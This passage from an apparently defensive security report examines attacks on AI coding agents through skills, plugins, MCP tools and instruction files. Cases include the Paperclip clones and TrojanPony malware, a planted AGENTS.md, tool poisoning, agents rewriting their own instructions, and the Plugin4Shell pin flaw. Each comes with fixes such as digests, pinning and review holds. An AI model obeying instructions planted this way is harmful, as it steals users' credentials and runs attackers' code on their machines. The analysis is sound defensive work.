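| 2 August | Vercel and GitHub removed the listings and repositories | Gone from both sites |

A careful reviewer who read the skills on 5 July would have found nothing wrong with the text, because it was genuine. The only warning sign was the publisher's name, which a user could have caught by following the link from Paperclip's site instead of searching the registry.

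After 11 July, a reviewer who read only the main SKILL.md files would still have missed the harmful directions. Those files described legitimate tasks, and the harmful directions were in the setup guide, which the agent was to open only if Paperclip needed installing or starting. Several skills also referred the agent to another skill that pointed to the guide. This misused the staged loading of skills. A reviewer has to read every file in the folder and any other skill that those files refer to.

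The guide also described the attacker's copy as the "only supported" way to install Paperclip and warned agents not to use the genuine package. An agent that looked in the skill for the correct source would have found the attacker's address.

The malicious directions led the agent to run a program that collected login keys, cloud credentials and other secrets from the machine and sent them to the attacker. The same attacker published two Python packages with similar malware on PyPI, the main public registry for Python software. Security researchers spotted the first package in under two hours and the second within one, but the malicious skills stayed up for three weeks and appeared on skills.sh's trending list. This is probably partly because scanners have looked for malicious code in packages for years, while the attack through the skills began with a line of setup advice in a document.

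By 2 August the family's install counters added up to more than 1.7 million. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* reported that total in its headline as downloads. The number of victims can't be inferred from it, because Zenity added up the counters of several related skills, and one user can install many of them or install the same one repeatedly. Individual skills showed counts of nearly 300,000. If users typically installed about six of the skills together, the total would represent only around 300,000 such installations, and fewer people. The counters also included installs from before 11 July, and an installed skill did harm only if the agent reached and followed the malicious directions. Zenity says it doesn't know how many people were affected.

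The install counts did help the attacker, though. On 11 July the leading skill showed 7,800 installs and six skills in the family together showed 46,600, enough for eighth place on the trending list. Some of those installs dated from when the text was clean. Registries could reduce this problem by resetting a skill's install count when its files change, or by showing a separate count for each version. An author who fixed a typo would lose the headline number, but that seems a minor drawback.

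Vercel and GitHub removed the skills within 12 hours of Zenity's report. Copies may survive in other repositories, in registries that had indexed them and on users' machines. Zenity advises anyone whose agent ran the malicious code to treat the machine as compromised and replace its credentials, since deleting the skill would not stop an attacker from using stolen keys.

TechRadar adds that Zenity found dozens of other malicious or dangerous skills and hundreds of package names that someone had reserved but left empty, apparently for future attacks. An agent following an install instruction with a misspelled or invented name could install one of those packages once its owner adds content to it.

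### 487 repositories with the same malware

Attackers sometimes put malware in a copied skill from the start, before it has gained users. In November 2026 the security company AIR Security reported a campaign it named TrojanPony, which had been running since July. According to ThreatRoundup's *Fake ‘Improved’ Claude Skills Are Planting a Windows Trojan* (2026), the attacker published "improved" versions of popular skills and plugins, including ponytail and andrej-karpathy-skills. Each contained a program that installed password-stealing malware on Windows. The fakes kept the originals' functions, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *速查：专盯AI Skills的新型攻击肆虐网络，超480个开源仓库沦陷* (2026), so a user who tried one would have seen it work as expected.

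On 26 November AIR Security counted 487 public GitHub repositories that contained the malware:

| Type of repository | Number |
|---|---|
| Surviving forks of the fake skills | 413 |
| Copies of a fake PC version of the game Grand Theft Auto VI | 51 |
| Real projects of one developer, which the attacker changed with a stolen access token | 20 |
| Fake AI desktop applications | 3 |

The account that first published the fake skills had been deleted by then, but the forks remained. This persistence also lets a community maintain a skill after its author abandons it. GitHub would have had to find and remove each fork separately, and users searching for the skill could still find one.

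The figure of 487 counts repositories and is a poor guide to the number of infected computers. Bots had made 50 of the 51 game copies, and some of the skill forks may have had no users. GitHub stars, which users give to projects they like, were an unreliable sign of popularity too. Five of the malicious repositories had 2,482 stars between them, and the researchers suspected that someone had inflated the number. Baskin (2026), in *Over 3,500 GitHub Repositories Distribute Mops Stealer Through Fake Software Downloads*, later mapped a much larger set of repositories spreading malware of the same name. That count covers fake software downloads in general, so it doesn't show that there were thousands of fake skills.

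The scanners' failure is more worrying than the count. On 26 November one of the malicious skills was still on skills.sh, and its page showed passes from three independent security audits. The skill ran a genuine updater for the text editor Notepad++, validly signed by its publisher, and the updater loaded a malicious file that the attacker had put beside it. A signature on one file doesn't show that the others in the folder are safe, so an audit has to cover the whole folder.

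The included Windows program was a simpler warning sign, because a skill that consists of advice to a model rarely needs one. A registry could hold back any skill that contains compiled programs until a person has looked at it, though this would delay the few skills that have good reason to include them.

ThreatRoundup advises readers to install skills only from the original author's repository and to avoid forks they can't trace. This is good advice for most users and would have stopped the fake skills, but it would not have protected anyone who downloaded the 20 hijacked projects, which were in their real authors' repositories. Users who follow it also can't get corrections to an abandoned skill unless someone has documented where a fork came from.

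### An AGENTS.md in the Downloads folder

Host programs recognise AGENTS.md by its filename and location, so any file with that name in the right folder can become an agent's instructions. A planted file therefore doesn't have to imitate any particular skill.

On 22 October 2026, Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* reported that the firm's monitoring software had stopped a coding agent on a customer's computer from installing a known malicious package. The researchers traced the request to an AGENTS.md file in the user's Downloads folder, where the agent was running. The file was 13 KB long and looked like ordinary engineering guidelines, according to *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026). Near its end, the file presented the malicious package as a tool to set up before starting the user's task.

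Nobody knows how the file got there. The researchers showed that a web page can save a file to the Downloads folder without asking, and can choose its name and contents. That is a plausible explanation, but the case doesn't prove it.

The firm then reproduced the attack in its own tests. Codex ran the planted command in more than 90% of attempts. Claude Code did so in about half, rulestack (2026) reports in *A web page can drop AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md into ~/Downloads*. Even the lower rate would be high enough for an attacker, though both rates concern one particular attack under test conditions. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten* that Forever Security sells monitoring for AI agents and that its report also serves as advertising.

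About half of Forever Security's customers had run an agent in the Downloads folder. Someone might do this to sort old files or summarise a PDF that has just arrived. Claude Code's newer support for AGENTS.md also widens the exposure, because a file written for Codex can now affect Claude Code users who have no CLAUDE.md. Having a CLAUDE.md is a weak defence, since a web page can just as easily save a file with that name.

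Comparing digests would not have helped the customer, because there was no approved original to compare the file with. The customer needed to ask whether any instruction file belonged in the Downloads folder. Everything in that folder came from somewhere else and, unlike a repository, it has no history of who added each file.

OpenAI and Anthropic should do more to protect users, although Forever Security argues that they have nothing to patch because the agents were following instruction files as designed. The firm notes that operating systems already refuse to run a downloaded program until the user approves it. A host program could treat a downloaded instruction file the same way, or ignore instruction files in the Downloads folder unless the user asks for them. Some users would approve the file without reading it, but they would at least learn that it was there. In the meantime, users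 can move the files they want to work on into a new, empty folder and start the agent there.

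## How instructions change after someone has approved them

When a user approves a skill, a tool or a project folder, the host program may record only its name or location, not its contents. If someone changes the contents later, the old approval still applies and the user gets no new prompt. Programmers call this flaw time-of-check to time-of-use, because a program checks something at one moment and uses it at another. The gap is often a few milliseconds in ordinary software, but Antunovic points out in *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* that it can be weeks or months with an agent's instructions.

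The Paperclip clones, which turned malicious once they had users, exploited this gap through edits to the skills' own files. Content can also change in places that a reviewer of those files would never look at:

| What someone approved | What changed afterwards | Check that would have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| A skill that links to a web page | The page | Comparing the page with the one the reviewer read |
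| A repository's address | The owner of the address, and then the files | Comparing the repository's commit or permanent ID with a recorded one |
| A tool, by its name | The tool's description, or the command that starts it | Comparing the whole definition with a stored digest |
| A project folder | An instruction file that an earlier agent run rewrote | Comparing the file with the last committed copy before each run |

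### A clean skill with a changing link

In June 2026 AIR Security, the firm that later reported TrojanPony, described a test skill it had published to exploit this gap. The skill, brand-landingpage, interviewed users about their brand and built a landing page with Stitch, Google's design tool. AIR had a commercial interest in the result because it was launching a managed skill marketplace, as The Hacker News (2026) notes.

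AIR first made the skill look trustworthy. It submitted the skill to a GitHub repository with 156 skills and around 36,000 stars, and the submission was merged after a few days. The skill then appeared alongside the repository's star count, although people had given those stars for other work. AIR also ran an Instagram ad aimed at marketers, salespeople and designers, who are probably less likely than programmers to read a skill's SKILL.md file before installing the skill.

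The skill linked to installation directions for Stitch's software instead of including them. The link used a domain that AIR controlled and at first led to Google's genuine documentation. AIR tested the skill against scanners from Cisco and NVIDIA and those used by skills.sh, and all of them passed it because they examined only the files in the package. Once many people had installed the skill, AIR changed the page to tell agents to download and run a script. The script only sent the user's email address to AIR, but an attacker's script could have read files or reached company systems with whatever access the agent had.

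A careful human reviewer might well have passed the skill too. In *Anatomy of a Malicious AI Skill*, Hoppe (2026) finds nothing in the file's directions that a well-meaning author would have written differently. Stitch's software is new and changes often, so it makes sense to send the agent to the current documentation and let it handle the installation. Only the address was wrong, because Google hosts Stitch on its own domain. A reviewer who didn't know that had little reason to question a domain with the product's name in it.

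Comparing digests of the skill's folder would not have revealed the switch, because SKILL.md did not change. Pinning the skill to an exact commit would have failed for the same reason. The simplest remedy is to copy the documentation into the skill's folder, so that one digest covers everything the agent reads. However, the copy goes out of date when Google changes its software, and the author then has to publish a new version.

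Some skills need a live page. A registry could periodically fetch the linked pages again and hold back the skill if they change, though a hostile website can show one page to a registry and another to an agent. A host program could also let a skill fetch pages only from approved domains. That would work if the reviewer compared each domain with the one on the vendor's own site, and this comparison would have exposed AIR's test on the first day. Anthropic's documentation warns that skills that fetch external pages are risky because the content can change after someone has vetted the skill. According to The Hacker News, real attackers had been using the method for months before AIR's test.

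### Where the figure of 26,000 agents comes from

AIR says the skill reached about 26,000 agents, some on corporate accounts. It counted the email addresses that the script sent back. In principle this is better than an install count, because an address arrived only if an agent had followed the changed page. But only AIR can see those messages, and The Hacker News describes the figure as unconfirmed and doesn't explain whether AIR counted a user twice if the script ran twice. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) also attributes the number to AIR, so the press coverage doesn't provide a second count.

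Hoppe, who works independently of AIR, checked the submission, its review and the file itself on GitHub. These records confirm that the skill existed and contained the link, and that the repository accepted it. Hoppe found the file still available on 23 September, three months after AIR published its report. GitHub's records can't show how many agents ran the script.

Two public counters give a rough idea of the skill's audience. The registry page, skills.sh's *brand-landingpage* (2026), first listed the skill on 2 May and showed 27,500 installs by 7 July. A smaller index, Vibe Index's *brand-landingpage* (2026), showed 30,624 by 29 July. Both numbers are close to AIR's, but they count installs rather than use. An installed skill does nothing until a user asks for something like a landing page, and anyone who used this one before the switch got the genuine documentation. If everybody had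 installed it through skills.sh, nearly every installation would have had to run after the switch to produce 26,000 messages, which is hard to believe. People could also have copied the skill straight from the repository, which would make AIR's figure more plausible. The counters make a large audience plausible, but the only evidence for the number of agents that followed the changed page is AIR's own claim.

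If the two sites use the same counter, about 3,000 of those installs happened in July, after AIR had revealed the test. Every remaining copy sends agents to AIR's domain. If AIR let the registration lapse, someone else could buy the domain and write new instructions for all those agents.

### Repositories that change hands

An attacker can also take over an address that people already trust. A GitHub repository's address includes its owner's account name. If the owner renames the account, GitHub redirects the old address to the new one. But anyone can then register the old account name and may be able to create a repository at the old address. Links to that address in a skill registry would then lead to the new repository's files. GitHub permanently retires the names of repositories that have passed a certain number of downloads, which protects popular projects but not less popular ones.

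The usual advice to install only from the original author's repository doesn't help here, because the address did belong to the author. A copy already on a user's disk stays genuine until the next installation or update.

AIR has published the largest numbers on this problem. *Plugin4Shell*, its article of 17 September 2026, cites the company's earlier SkillJacking research and gives totals of 925 hijacked skills, all already in use, and 134,000 affected agents. The article, which also promotes AIR's products, gives the totals in one sentence and describes no method. It doesn't explain how AIR counted agents, or whether "hijacked" means that AIR replaced the skills' files or only showed that it could. The totals are therefore hard to use as evidence of anything more than that such takeovers are possible.

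Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) report smaller numbers in *Context Matters*, an academic study of 238,180 distinct skills collected from three registries and GitHub. They looked for registry links that depended on abandoned account names, registered those names, and checked whether GitHub would accept the old repository names again. They didn't create any repositories, so the existing redirects kept working, and they kept the accounts so that nobody else could use them.

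They found seven repositories open to takeover, with 121 skills between them. Five, with 77 skills, were listed on skills.sh, and the other two, with 44 skills, were on a smaller registry called SkillsDirectory. The most popular of the seven repositories had 159 stars. Download counts on skills.sh show a median of 25 downloads for the exposed skills listed there and a maximum of 2,032.

The two sets of numbers may be compatible. AIR's totals average about 145 agents per skill, well above a median of 25, but a few popular skills can pull an average far above the median. Holzbauer and colleagues also tested only repositories with at least five stars, because they had to register each account by hand. Their registry data dates from March 2026, and the registries were growing quickly, so more exposed repositories may have appeared by September. The academic count is best read as a minimum for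 early 2026, but it is still the better guide to the problem because other researchers can check its method.

A skill's address can also stop leading to its content without any attack. The same study found 21,800 skills that were still listed in registries but no longer in their repositories, and 188 repositories that had become private or required a login. These cases are mostly a nuisance because the download fails and the user notices, whereas after a takeover the download still works.

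Whether a registry is exposed depends on where it keeps the files. When a user installs a skill, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory's command-line tool download it directly from GitHub. ClawHub stores and distributes its own copy, so a later change of owner on GitHub doesn't affect what users receive. Holzbauer and colleagues recommended ClawHub's approach to the affected registries, and argue for permanent snapshots of skills and clearer records of where each one came from. A registry that stores copies has to pay for storage, and its users get an author's corrections only when the author publishes them there.

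A registry that keeps linking to GitHub could store GitHub's numeric ID for each repository. The ID stays the same when a repository is renamed, but a new repository under the old name gets a different one, so the registry could stop the download if the ID has changed. A user who has pinned a commit should also be safe, provided the host program confirms that it received that commit. According to AIR, four major coding agents did not confirm this.

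### Tools that change after consent

MCP, the protocol that connects agents to outside tools, had similar problems in 2025. An MCP server is a program that offers tools to an agent, such as a search of a company's database. The server describes each tool, and the host program puts these descriptions into the model's context to guide when the model uses each tool. A description therefore influences the model much as an instruction file does, though it may come from a server that someone else runs.

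On 1 April 2025 the security company Invariant Labs warned in its *MCP Security Notification* about malicious instructions in tool descriptions. It called the problem tool poisoning and explained that such instructions could lead a model to leak private data or take actions the user had not authorised. The company listed Anthropic, OpenAI, Zapier and Cursor among those affected.

A user who reads a tool's description before approving it may catch an attack in it, but the server can supply a different description later. Willison (2025) relays another writer's warning about this tactic, known as a "rug pull". In the example, a tool looks safe when the user approves it, but a week later it is sending the user's API keys (passwords for online services) to an attacker. The user has installed nothing new, and if the server runs on someone else's machine, there may be no changed file to find.

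A host program could detect a changed tool definition by storing a hash of each tool's definition and comparing it with a hash of the current one. According to the security wiki OffSec ML, Invariant Labs' scanner, mcp-scan, does this under the name tool pinning. The comparison can't detect a server that changes what a tool does without changing its definition. OffSec ML advises users to also run MCP servers in isolation rather than rely on scanning alone.

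A related flaw in Cursor involved the commands that start MCP servers. A project can include a configuration file that lists servers and the command that starts each one on the developer's machine. Cursor asked for approval the first time an entry appeared, but Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *CVE-2025-54136*, found that it tied the approval only to the entry's name. Someone could replace a harmless command with a malicious one under the same name, and Cursor would run it every time the developer opened the project, without asking again. The three researchers work for Check Point, which sells security products, but Cursor confirmed the flaw in its own advisory, as The Hacker News' *Cursor AI Code Editor Vulnerability* (2025) reported.

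To exploit the flaw, an attacker needed permission to change a branch the developer was using, or some way to write files on the developer's machine, according to OpenCVE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals*. A malicious colleague could have done it, or someone using a colleague's stolen account. The official severity score was 7.2 out of 10.

Check Point reported the flaw to Cursor on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released a fixed version, 1.3, on 29 July. Check Point's tests showed that any change to an entry, even an added space, now brings up a new approval prompt. The release notes didn't mention the flaw, so anyone relying on them had no sign that the update was urgent. The public vulnerability record followed on 1 August and Check Point's article on 5 August.

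Cursor's fix ties the approval to the text of the entry, which is the right remedy for this flaw. But an entry usually names a program rather than containing it. If the command starts a script in the repository, someone can edit the script. If it fetches the newest release of a package, the package's author can change what runs. The entry's text stays the same in both cases, so checking only that text wouldn't trigger a new approval prompt. Developers can close part of this gap by naming an exact package version in the entry.

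### Agents that rewrite their own instructions

An agent that can edit a project's code can usually edit its AGENTS.md as well, because both are ordinary files in the same folder. People often want this. For example, a developer might ask an agent to write down the build steps it has just worked out for the next session. This access becomes dangerous when the agent has also read text from a stranger, because directions planted in that text may lead it to change AGENTS.md. The next run will then load the change as one of the project's own rules.

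At the Black Hat USA security conference in August 2026, researchers from the company Novee reported that an attacker could change the instructions agents load in OpenAI's own repository for Codex. *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (Underhill, 2026) describes a workflow with several automated stages in which AGENTS.md was writable, so an attacker's instructions could persist from one stage to the next. Novee also examined repositories belonging to Anthropic and Google, all with the vendors' default configurations, and showed that an attack could start from a single GitHub issue, which almost anyone can post on a public project.

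One stage of an automated workflow can change AGENTS.md after the team has approved it, and the next stage will read the changed version because nobody reviews the files between stages. The team can detect the change by comparing the file with the committed copy before each stage. Alternatively, it can start every stage from a fresh copy of the repository and pass along only the results that the next stage needs.

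OpenAI separated the stages in its own workflow and now documents AGENTS.md as an untrusted input. That protects OpenAI's repository, but other organisations have to change their own workflows, and the researchers warned that similar workflows may still be vulnerable. Underhill recommends that teams avoid sharing writable folders between agent runs and treat any file a workflow produces as untrusted until it has been checked.

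Aim Labs found a similar flaw in Cursor in 2025, CVE-2025-54135. According to SecurityWeek, Cursor didn't ask for approval when its agent created a sensitive MCP configuration file. Planted text could lead the agent to write one, and Cursor could then run the attacker's command. The flaw had a severity score of 8.6. It makes sense that it scored higher than the flaw Check Point found, since an attacker didn't need write access to the project and only had to get the agent to read some text.

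A host program could prevent much of this by asking the user before an agent changes any file that a later session will load as instructions or configuration. In an unattended run, it could refuse the change. Developers who let agents keep their own notes would be asked for approval more often, but they could move the notes to a separate file that the host program doesn't load automatically.

### Does trusting a folder cover what arrives later?

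Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI ask users whether they trust a project folder, and they remember the answer in later sessions. In February 2026 security researchers reported this to the three vendors as a vulnerability, because the answer still applies after the files have changed. All three closed the report without a fix, according to Antunovic, whose article promotes LucidShark, a tool that scans such files. Novee's findings later led the same vendors to make changes, though for different flaws:

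| Vendor | How it closed the February report | What it did in response to Novee |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | "Informative" | Released several patches for Claude Code |
| OpenAI | "P5/Informational" | Separated the stages of its own workflow and documented AGENTS.md as untrusted |
| Google | "Won't Fix" | Changed Gemini CLI's trust rules for runs without a user present |

According to Antunovic's summary, the vendors say this behaviour is by design. They argue that the user's approval of a directory covers later changes inside it, and that a prompt at every session would make the programs unusable. This is partly reasonable, since a project under active development may change many times a day, and someone who trusts a team's repository presumably wants the team's latest work.

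The objection to approving a folder only once is that the user approved it as it was then and couldn't have judged files that didn't exist yet. Antunovic gives the example of a software package whose installation script adds a hook to Claude Code's settings. Six months after the approval, an overnight session runs the hook, which sends the developer's access tokens to an attacker. The host program runs hooks itself, so even a very cautious model offers no protection.

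This example is weaker than it looks because a malicious installation script already runs on the developer's machine and could probably steal the same tokens without the agent's help. A stronger case is a change that arrives through the repository. Suppose an attacker with a stolen account adds a hook to a large update, and a reviewer approves the update without noticing the hook. Every developer who had already trusted the folder will then run the hook without being prompted.

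Antunovic also cites two Claude Code vulnerabilities, disclosed by Check Point, that let malicious project settings run code and steal credentials. The article doesn't establish that either attack needed a file to change after the user had approved it, so they are weak evidence about how long an approval should last.

The researchers proposed a compromise, which the vendors declined. The host program would store hashes of the security-sensitive files when the user trusts the folder and check the files against them at the start of each session. If a file had changed, the program would show the difference and ask the user again. Antunovic expects most developers to see such a prompt once a month at most but gives no data for this. The article's list of files to check includes CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, which a busy team may edit every week, so the prompts could easily be more frequent.

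Cursor's fix for MCP entries is already a small version of this compromise, which is some evidence that it can work. The case for it is strongest for hooks, MCP server definitions and permission settings, because these can run commands directly or widen what an agent may do, and most teams probably change them rarely. For CLAUDE.md and AGENTS.md, a short notice of the changed lines might be better than an approval prompt, because developers who see the same question every few days will soon approve it without reading. During an overnight session, nobody is there to approve a change, so the host program would have to stop or use the last approved copy.

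The compromise would not cover everything a trusted folder brings in. If a project's settings add a marketplace, hashing the settings file would detect a new marketplace address but not a change to the plugins at that address.

As Underhill describes them, none of the changes in the table makes a host program ask for approval again when a trusted folder's files change. Google's comes closest because it alters the trust rules themselves, but it applies only to runs without a user present. Google gave the underlying flaw the maximum severity score of 10.0. OpenAI's new warning about AGENTS.md is somewhat at odds with its answer in February, since Codex still loads that file as instructions in any folder the user has trusted. The two are consistent if OpenAI means the warning only for automated workflows that handle strangers' text. But a developer's own session can also read a stranger's bug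 report and then edit the AGENTS.md that a later session will load.

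## Pinning to an exact version, and checking that the pin held

When users trust a folder or a marketplace's address, they also accept whatever arrives there later. A pin instead names one exact commit or digest, and the host program should refuse anything else, even a newer version from the same author. If the host program checks what it downloads against the pin, an attacker who takes over the author's repository can't replace the approved files. Until the summer of 2026, four of the most popular host programs did not make this check.

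### Branches, tags, commits and digests

A marketplace entry that fetches a plugin with git can specify a branch, a tag or a commit. A branch name points to the newest commit on a line of development. A tag is a name an author gives to one commit, usually to mark a release such as v1.0.0. A commit's hash changes whenever the files change, as does a zip archive's digest.

Suppose a marketplace maintainer listed quality-review on Monday, and its author added the line about passwords on Thursday:

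| What Monday's entry names | What the publisher can change later | When users can get Thursday's line |
|---|---|---|
| A branch | Everything, with each new commit | At the next update |
| A tag | Everything, by moving the tag | When the author moves the tag or the maintainer enters a new one |
| A commit | Nothing, although the publisher can delete the repository | When the maintainer enters the new commit |
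| An archive's digest | Nothing, although the publisher can delete or replace the archive, and installation then fails | When the maintainer enters the new digest |

Existing Claude Code users also need the version string to change, or they keep the cached copy.

Tags are the most misleading of the four because v1.0.0 looks like a fixed version. CopilotKit's *TanStack Supply Chain Attack and How to Lock Down GitHub Actions* warns that an attacker with a maintainer's account can move a tag to malicious code. In the company's audit, nearly every repository used tags to fetch GitHub Actions, which are reusable steps for automated builds. GitHub (2025) had already added a policy option for pinning actions to commits. A similar option for plugins would help companies that don't want to check every marketplace entry by hand.

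### What Claude Code can pin

In Claude Code, an entry for a git-hosted plugin has one field for a branch or tag and another for a full 40-character commit hash. If the maintainer fills in both, Claude Code installs the commit with that hash. Installation then usually works even if the author deletes the branch or tag, provided the commit is still reachable in the repository. Some git servers, such as AWS CodeCommit, can't supply a commit by its hash alone, so the branch or tag must still exist on those servers.

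According to Anthropic, users who add a git-hosted marketplace can pin its catalogue to a branch or a tag but not to a commit. The catalogue's maintainer can therefore change any plugin's pin, and users receive the new pin when they refresh the catalogue. This is partly intentional, because corrections need a way to reach users. But commit pins then protect users only from a plugin's author, not from the catalogue's maintainer or an attacker with the maintainer's account.

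Plugins stored in the catalogue's own repository can't be pinned separately, because their entries contain only a path. To pin such a plugin to a commit, a company would have to keep it in a separate repository and list it from there.

For a zip archive, the maintainer can enter a SHA-256 digest. Claude Code computes the digest of every download and refuses to install the plugin if the two differ. The digest is optional. Without one, Claude Code still requires an encrypted connection, which protects the file in transit but doesn't help if someone has replaced it on the server.

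Plugins can also come from npm, where an entry can specify an exact version or a range. A range lets the publisher supply newer releases without any change to the entry. An exact version number is closer to a pin, but it is still a label, so it holds only as long as the registry stops publishers from reusing it.

### Plugin4Shell: four programs that didn't check

A host program that requests a pinned commit from git still has to check which commit it received, even when git reports success. In May 2026, researchers at AIR found that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI all skipped this check. They named the flaw Plugin4Shell, told the vendors in June and published their findings on 17 September.

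An attacker needed control of the plugin's repository to exploit the flaw. That could be the plugin's author, someone with a stolen account, or someone who had taken over an abandoned repository. The attacker could then get the host program to install different files while the pin still appeared to hold. This could work even if the marketplace was honest and its review thorough, because the mistake happened on the user's machine. The malicious plugin would run with the user's own access to files and company systems.

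AIR calls the attack "zero-click" because an automatic update could install the malicious files without the user doing anything. *Claude Code・Codex・GitHub Copilot・Gemini CLIに0クリックRCE「Plugin4Shell」 プラグイン更新のSHA固定を回避* (三村, 2026) also reports that Claude Code and Codex update plugins automatically by default. This is only partly right for Claude Code, which turns automatic updates off by default for Anthropic's community marketplace and third-party ones, so users of those marketplaces would have had to start the update themselves. That is weak protection, since a careful user updates plugins regularly.

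The risk also depended on where a plugin's author hosted it. GitHub blocks something the attack needed in three of the four programs, so plugins hosted there were safe from that version of the attack. AIR acknowledges that plugins on Bitbucket or a company's own git server were still vulnerable. GitHub's protection didn't help users of Gemini CLI, which had a slightly different version of the flaw.

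The "millions of agents affected" in AIR's headline can only mean people who used the four programs. By late September nobody had reported a real attack. AIR, which says the flaw did not affect its own marketplace, also had a commercial reason to make the problem sound large. The flaw is well established, since Anthropic and OpenAI both fixed it.

### Which programs have a fix

This was the position in late September 2026:

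| Host program | Fixed version | What the vendor has said or done |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 2.1.179, released on 16 June | Anthropic confirmed the fix to AIR on 17 June |
| Codex | 0.146.0 | OpenAI's changelog lists the new check, and AIR verified it on 12 August |
| GitHub Copilot | None announced | GitHub says the flaw doesn't affect Copilot |
| Gemini CLI | None planned | Google confirmed on 4 August that it is retiring the program and won't patch it |

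In a response to The Register, a GitHub spokesperson pointed to the protection on GitHub's hosting service, according to Pixel Magazine's *Falha 0-click em agentes de código IA expõe plugins a ataque total* (2026). AIR replied that Copilot also accepts marketplaces hosted elsewhere, such as on Bitbucket. AIR has the better argument, because the missing check is in Copilot and GitHub's protection covers only the plugins that GitHub hosts. Until GitHub adds the check, Copilot users can avoid the known attack by installing only plugins hosted on GitHub.

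It isn't clear how many Copilot users could pin a version. Xebia's *where github copilot extension points break governance* describes an install command that couldn't request a specific version and always fetched the newest files. GitHub's reference for the same command-line tool describes pinned installs as unaffected by later changes to the branch. Both accounts can be true if only a marketplace's maintainer can set the pin, or GitHub may have added pins after Xebia looked.

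Google moved individual users from Gemini CLI to its successor, Antigravity CLI, in June. But 三村 reports that Gemini CLI continues for enterprise customers, who are therefore using a program with a published flaw and no planned fix. They should switch programs or stop installing plugins from git repositories they don't control.

Companies could easily have missed the fixes that did exist. The Hacker News reported that, as of 18 September, none of the four vendors had published an advisory and the flaw had no CVE number, the public identifier that many security tools use to flag outdated software. Claude Code's release notes for 2.1.179 covered scrolling and connection problems but didn't mention the fix, so a company that had frozen Claude Code at an older version had no public reason to update for 93 days. OpenAI's changelog did mention its fix, in a line that read "Verify Git plugin SHA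 checkouts".

### Comparing the result with the pin

The fix for Plugin4Shell is a small check. After the download, the host program looks up which commit is on disk, compares it with the pin and stops if they differ. A marketplace can't run this check for the user because it has no access to what arrives on the user's machine.

A pin requests an exact version, but someone must compare the result with the pin to know that it held. The four programs sent the right request, and the catalogue listed the right commit. Archive pins, which need Claude Code 2.1.224 or later, include this comparison. Other tools may well accept a pin without checking the result, so a company should test this before relying on one. For an archive, it can enter a wrong digest and confirm that installation fails.

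The comparison has to cover the files the agent will load, and it has to happen before any of the plugin's hooks or scripts run. A company can also record digests of the files it reviewed and check employees' cached copies against them. This check would have caught a Plugin4Shell attack even in an unpatched program, but only after installation. It should skip downloaded JavaScript packages, because Claude Code adds them to the cached copy and they would cause false alarms.

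Even a perfect match with the pinned version doesn't show that the version was any good. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, describe ClawHavoc, a campaign that placed nearly 1,200 malicious skills in a major marketplace. Anyone who pinned one of those versions would have received the same malicious files at every installation.

### How long a fix waits behind a pin

Pins keep out good changes as well as bad ones. If a company had pinned Monday's version of quality-review, its agents could keep copying passwords into reviews until someone moved the pin to Thursday's commit.

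Suppose the company reviews the plugin every 30 days and moves the pin to the newest release each time. It then gets each fix up to 30 days after release, depending on when the next review falls. If fixes are equally likely to come out on any day, the average delay is half the interval, or 15 days.

The company could instead let updates install automatically once a release is seven days old. This delays every fix by seven days, but if an attacker publishes a malicious release and the registry withdraws it on day 3, the company never installs it.

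Monthly reviews can still let that release in. A review has a 3 in 30 chance of falling within the three days when the malicious release is the newest one, and in that case the company installs it unless the reviewer notices the problem. The company could remove this risk by accepting only releases that are at least seven days old at each review, but fixes would then wait 22 days on average, because each one has to age for a week and then wait for the next review.

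The table compares these policies, and also shows what happens if the malicious release stays up for 22 days, as the malicious Paperclip clones did:

| Policy | Average wait for a fix | Malicious release withdrawn on day 3 | Malicious release withdrawn on day 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic updates with no delay | None | Installed | Installed |
| Automatic updates after 7 days | 7 days | Never installed | Installed on day 7 |
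| Review every 30 days, newest release | 15 days | 10% chance of installation | 73% chance of installation |
| Review every 30 days, only releases at least 7 days old | 22 days | Never installed | 50% chance of installation |

For a company that wants fixes quickly, a seven-day hold is better than a monthly review in the first two columns. The monthly review is better in the last column, and its advantage there is larger than the percentages show, because they are calculated as if the reviewer never spots a malicious change. If the reviewer caught half of the malicious changes, each percentage in the third row would be halved.

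### What the example assumes

The calculation assumes that reviews happen on schedule, take no time and always approve a genuine fix. If each review takes three days, the average wait rises from 15 days to 18. In practice, many pins probably stay in place much longer than a month. Most of the vulnerable packages in Li, Guo and colleagues' ClawHub study were still in the skills six months later, which suggests that vulnerable versions can remain in use when nobody is responsible for updating a pin.

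For the seven-day hold, the host program or the catalogue's maintainer has to check again on day 7 that the release is still available. The hold should start when the catalogue or registry first detects the release. The date in a git commit isn't a reliable measure of the release's age, because the committer can set it to anything.

The hold also has to restart whenever the files change. The Paperclip clones turned malicious nine days after the attacker created the repository, so a seven-day hold counted from that date would have ended two days before the malicious change. Restarting the hold at that change would have kept the malicious text out for another week.

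Neither policy helps when the harmful content sits outside the release, as it did on the web page that AIR's brand-landingpage skill linked to.

### How quickly do people find malicious releases?

A seven-day hold helps only if other people find most malicious releases within a week. In the cases already described, researchers spotted both of the Paperclip attacker's Python packages within two hours, but the malicious skills stayed up for 22 days. TrojanPony's campaign began in July, and one of its fake skills was still on skills.sh in late November.

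Even a one-day hold would have been enough for the Python packages in these two cases, but a seven-day hold would only have delayed the harm from the skills. A few incidents can't establish a typical detection time, and these are probably more conspicuous than most, since undiscovered attacks can't be timed. The comparison within the Paperclip campaign is still informative because the same attacker was behind the packages and the skills in the same period, and the packages were discovered hundreds of times faster.

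Companies should therefore expect a waiting period to protect them less with skills than with packages. A 30-day hold would have covered the Paperclip clones, but it would also delay every genuine fix by a month. It seems better to keep the hold at about a week and have someone read the changes to any skill that comes from outside the company. The one-week hold should become more effective as registries get better at scanning instructions as well as code.

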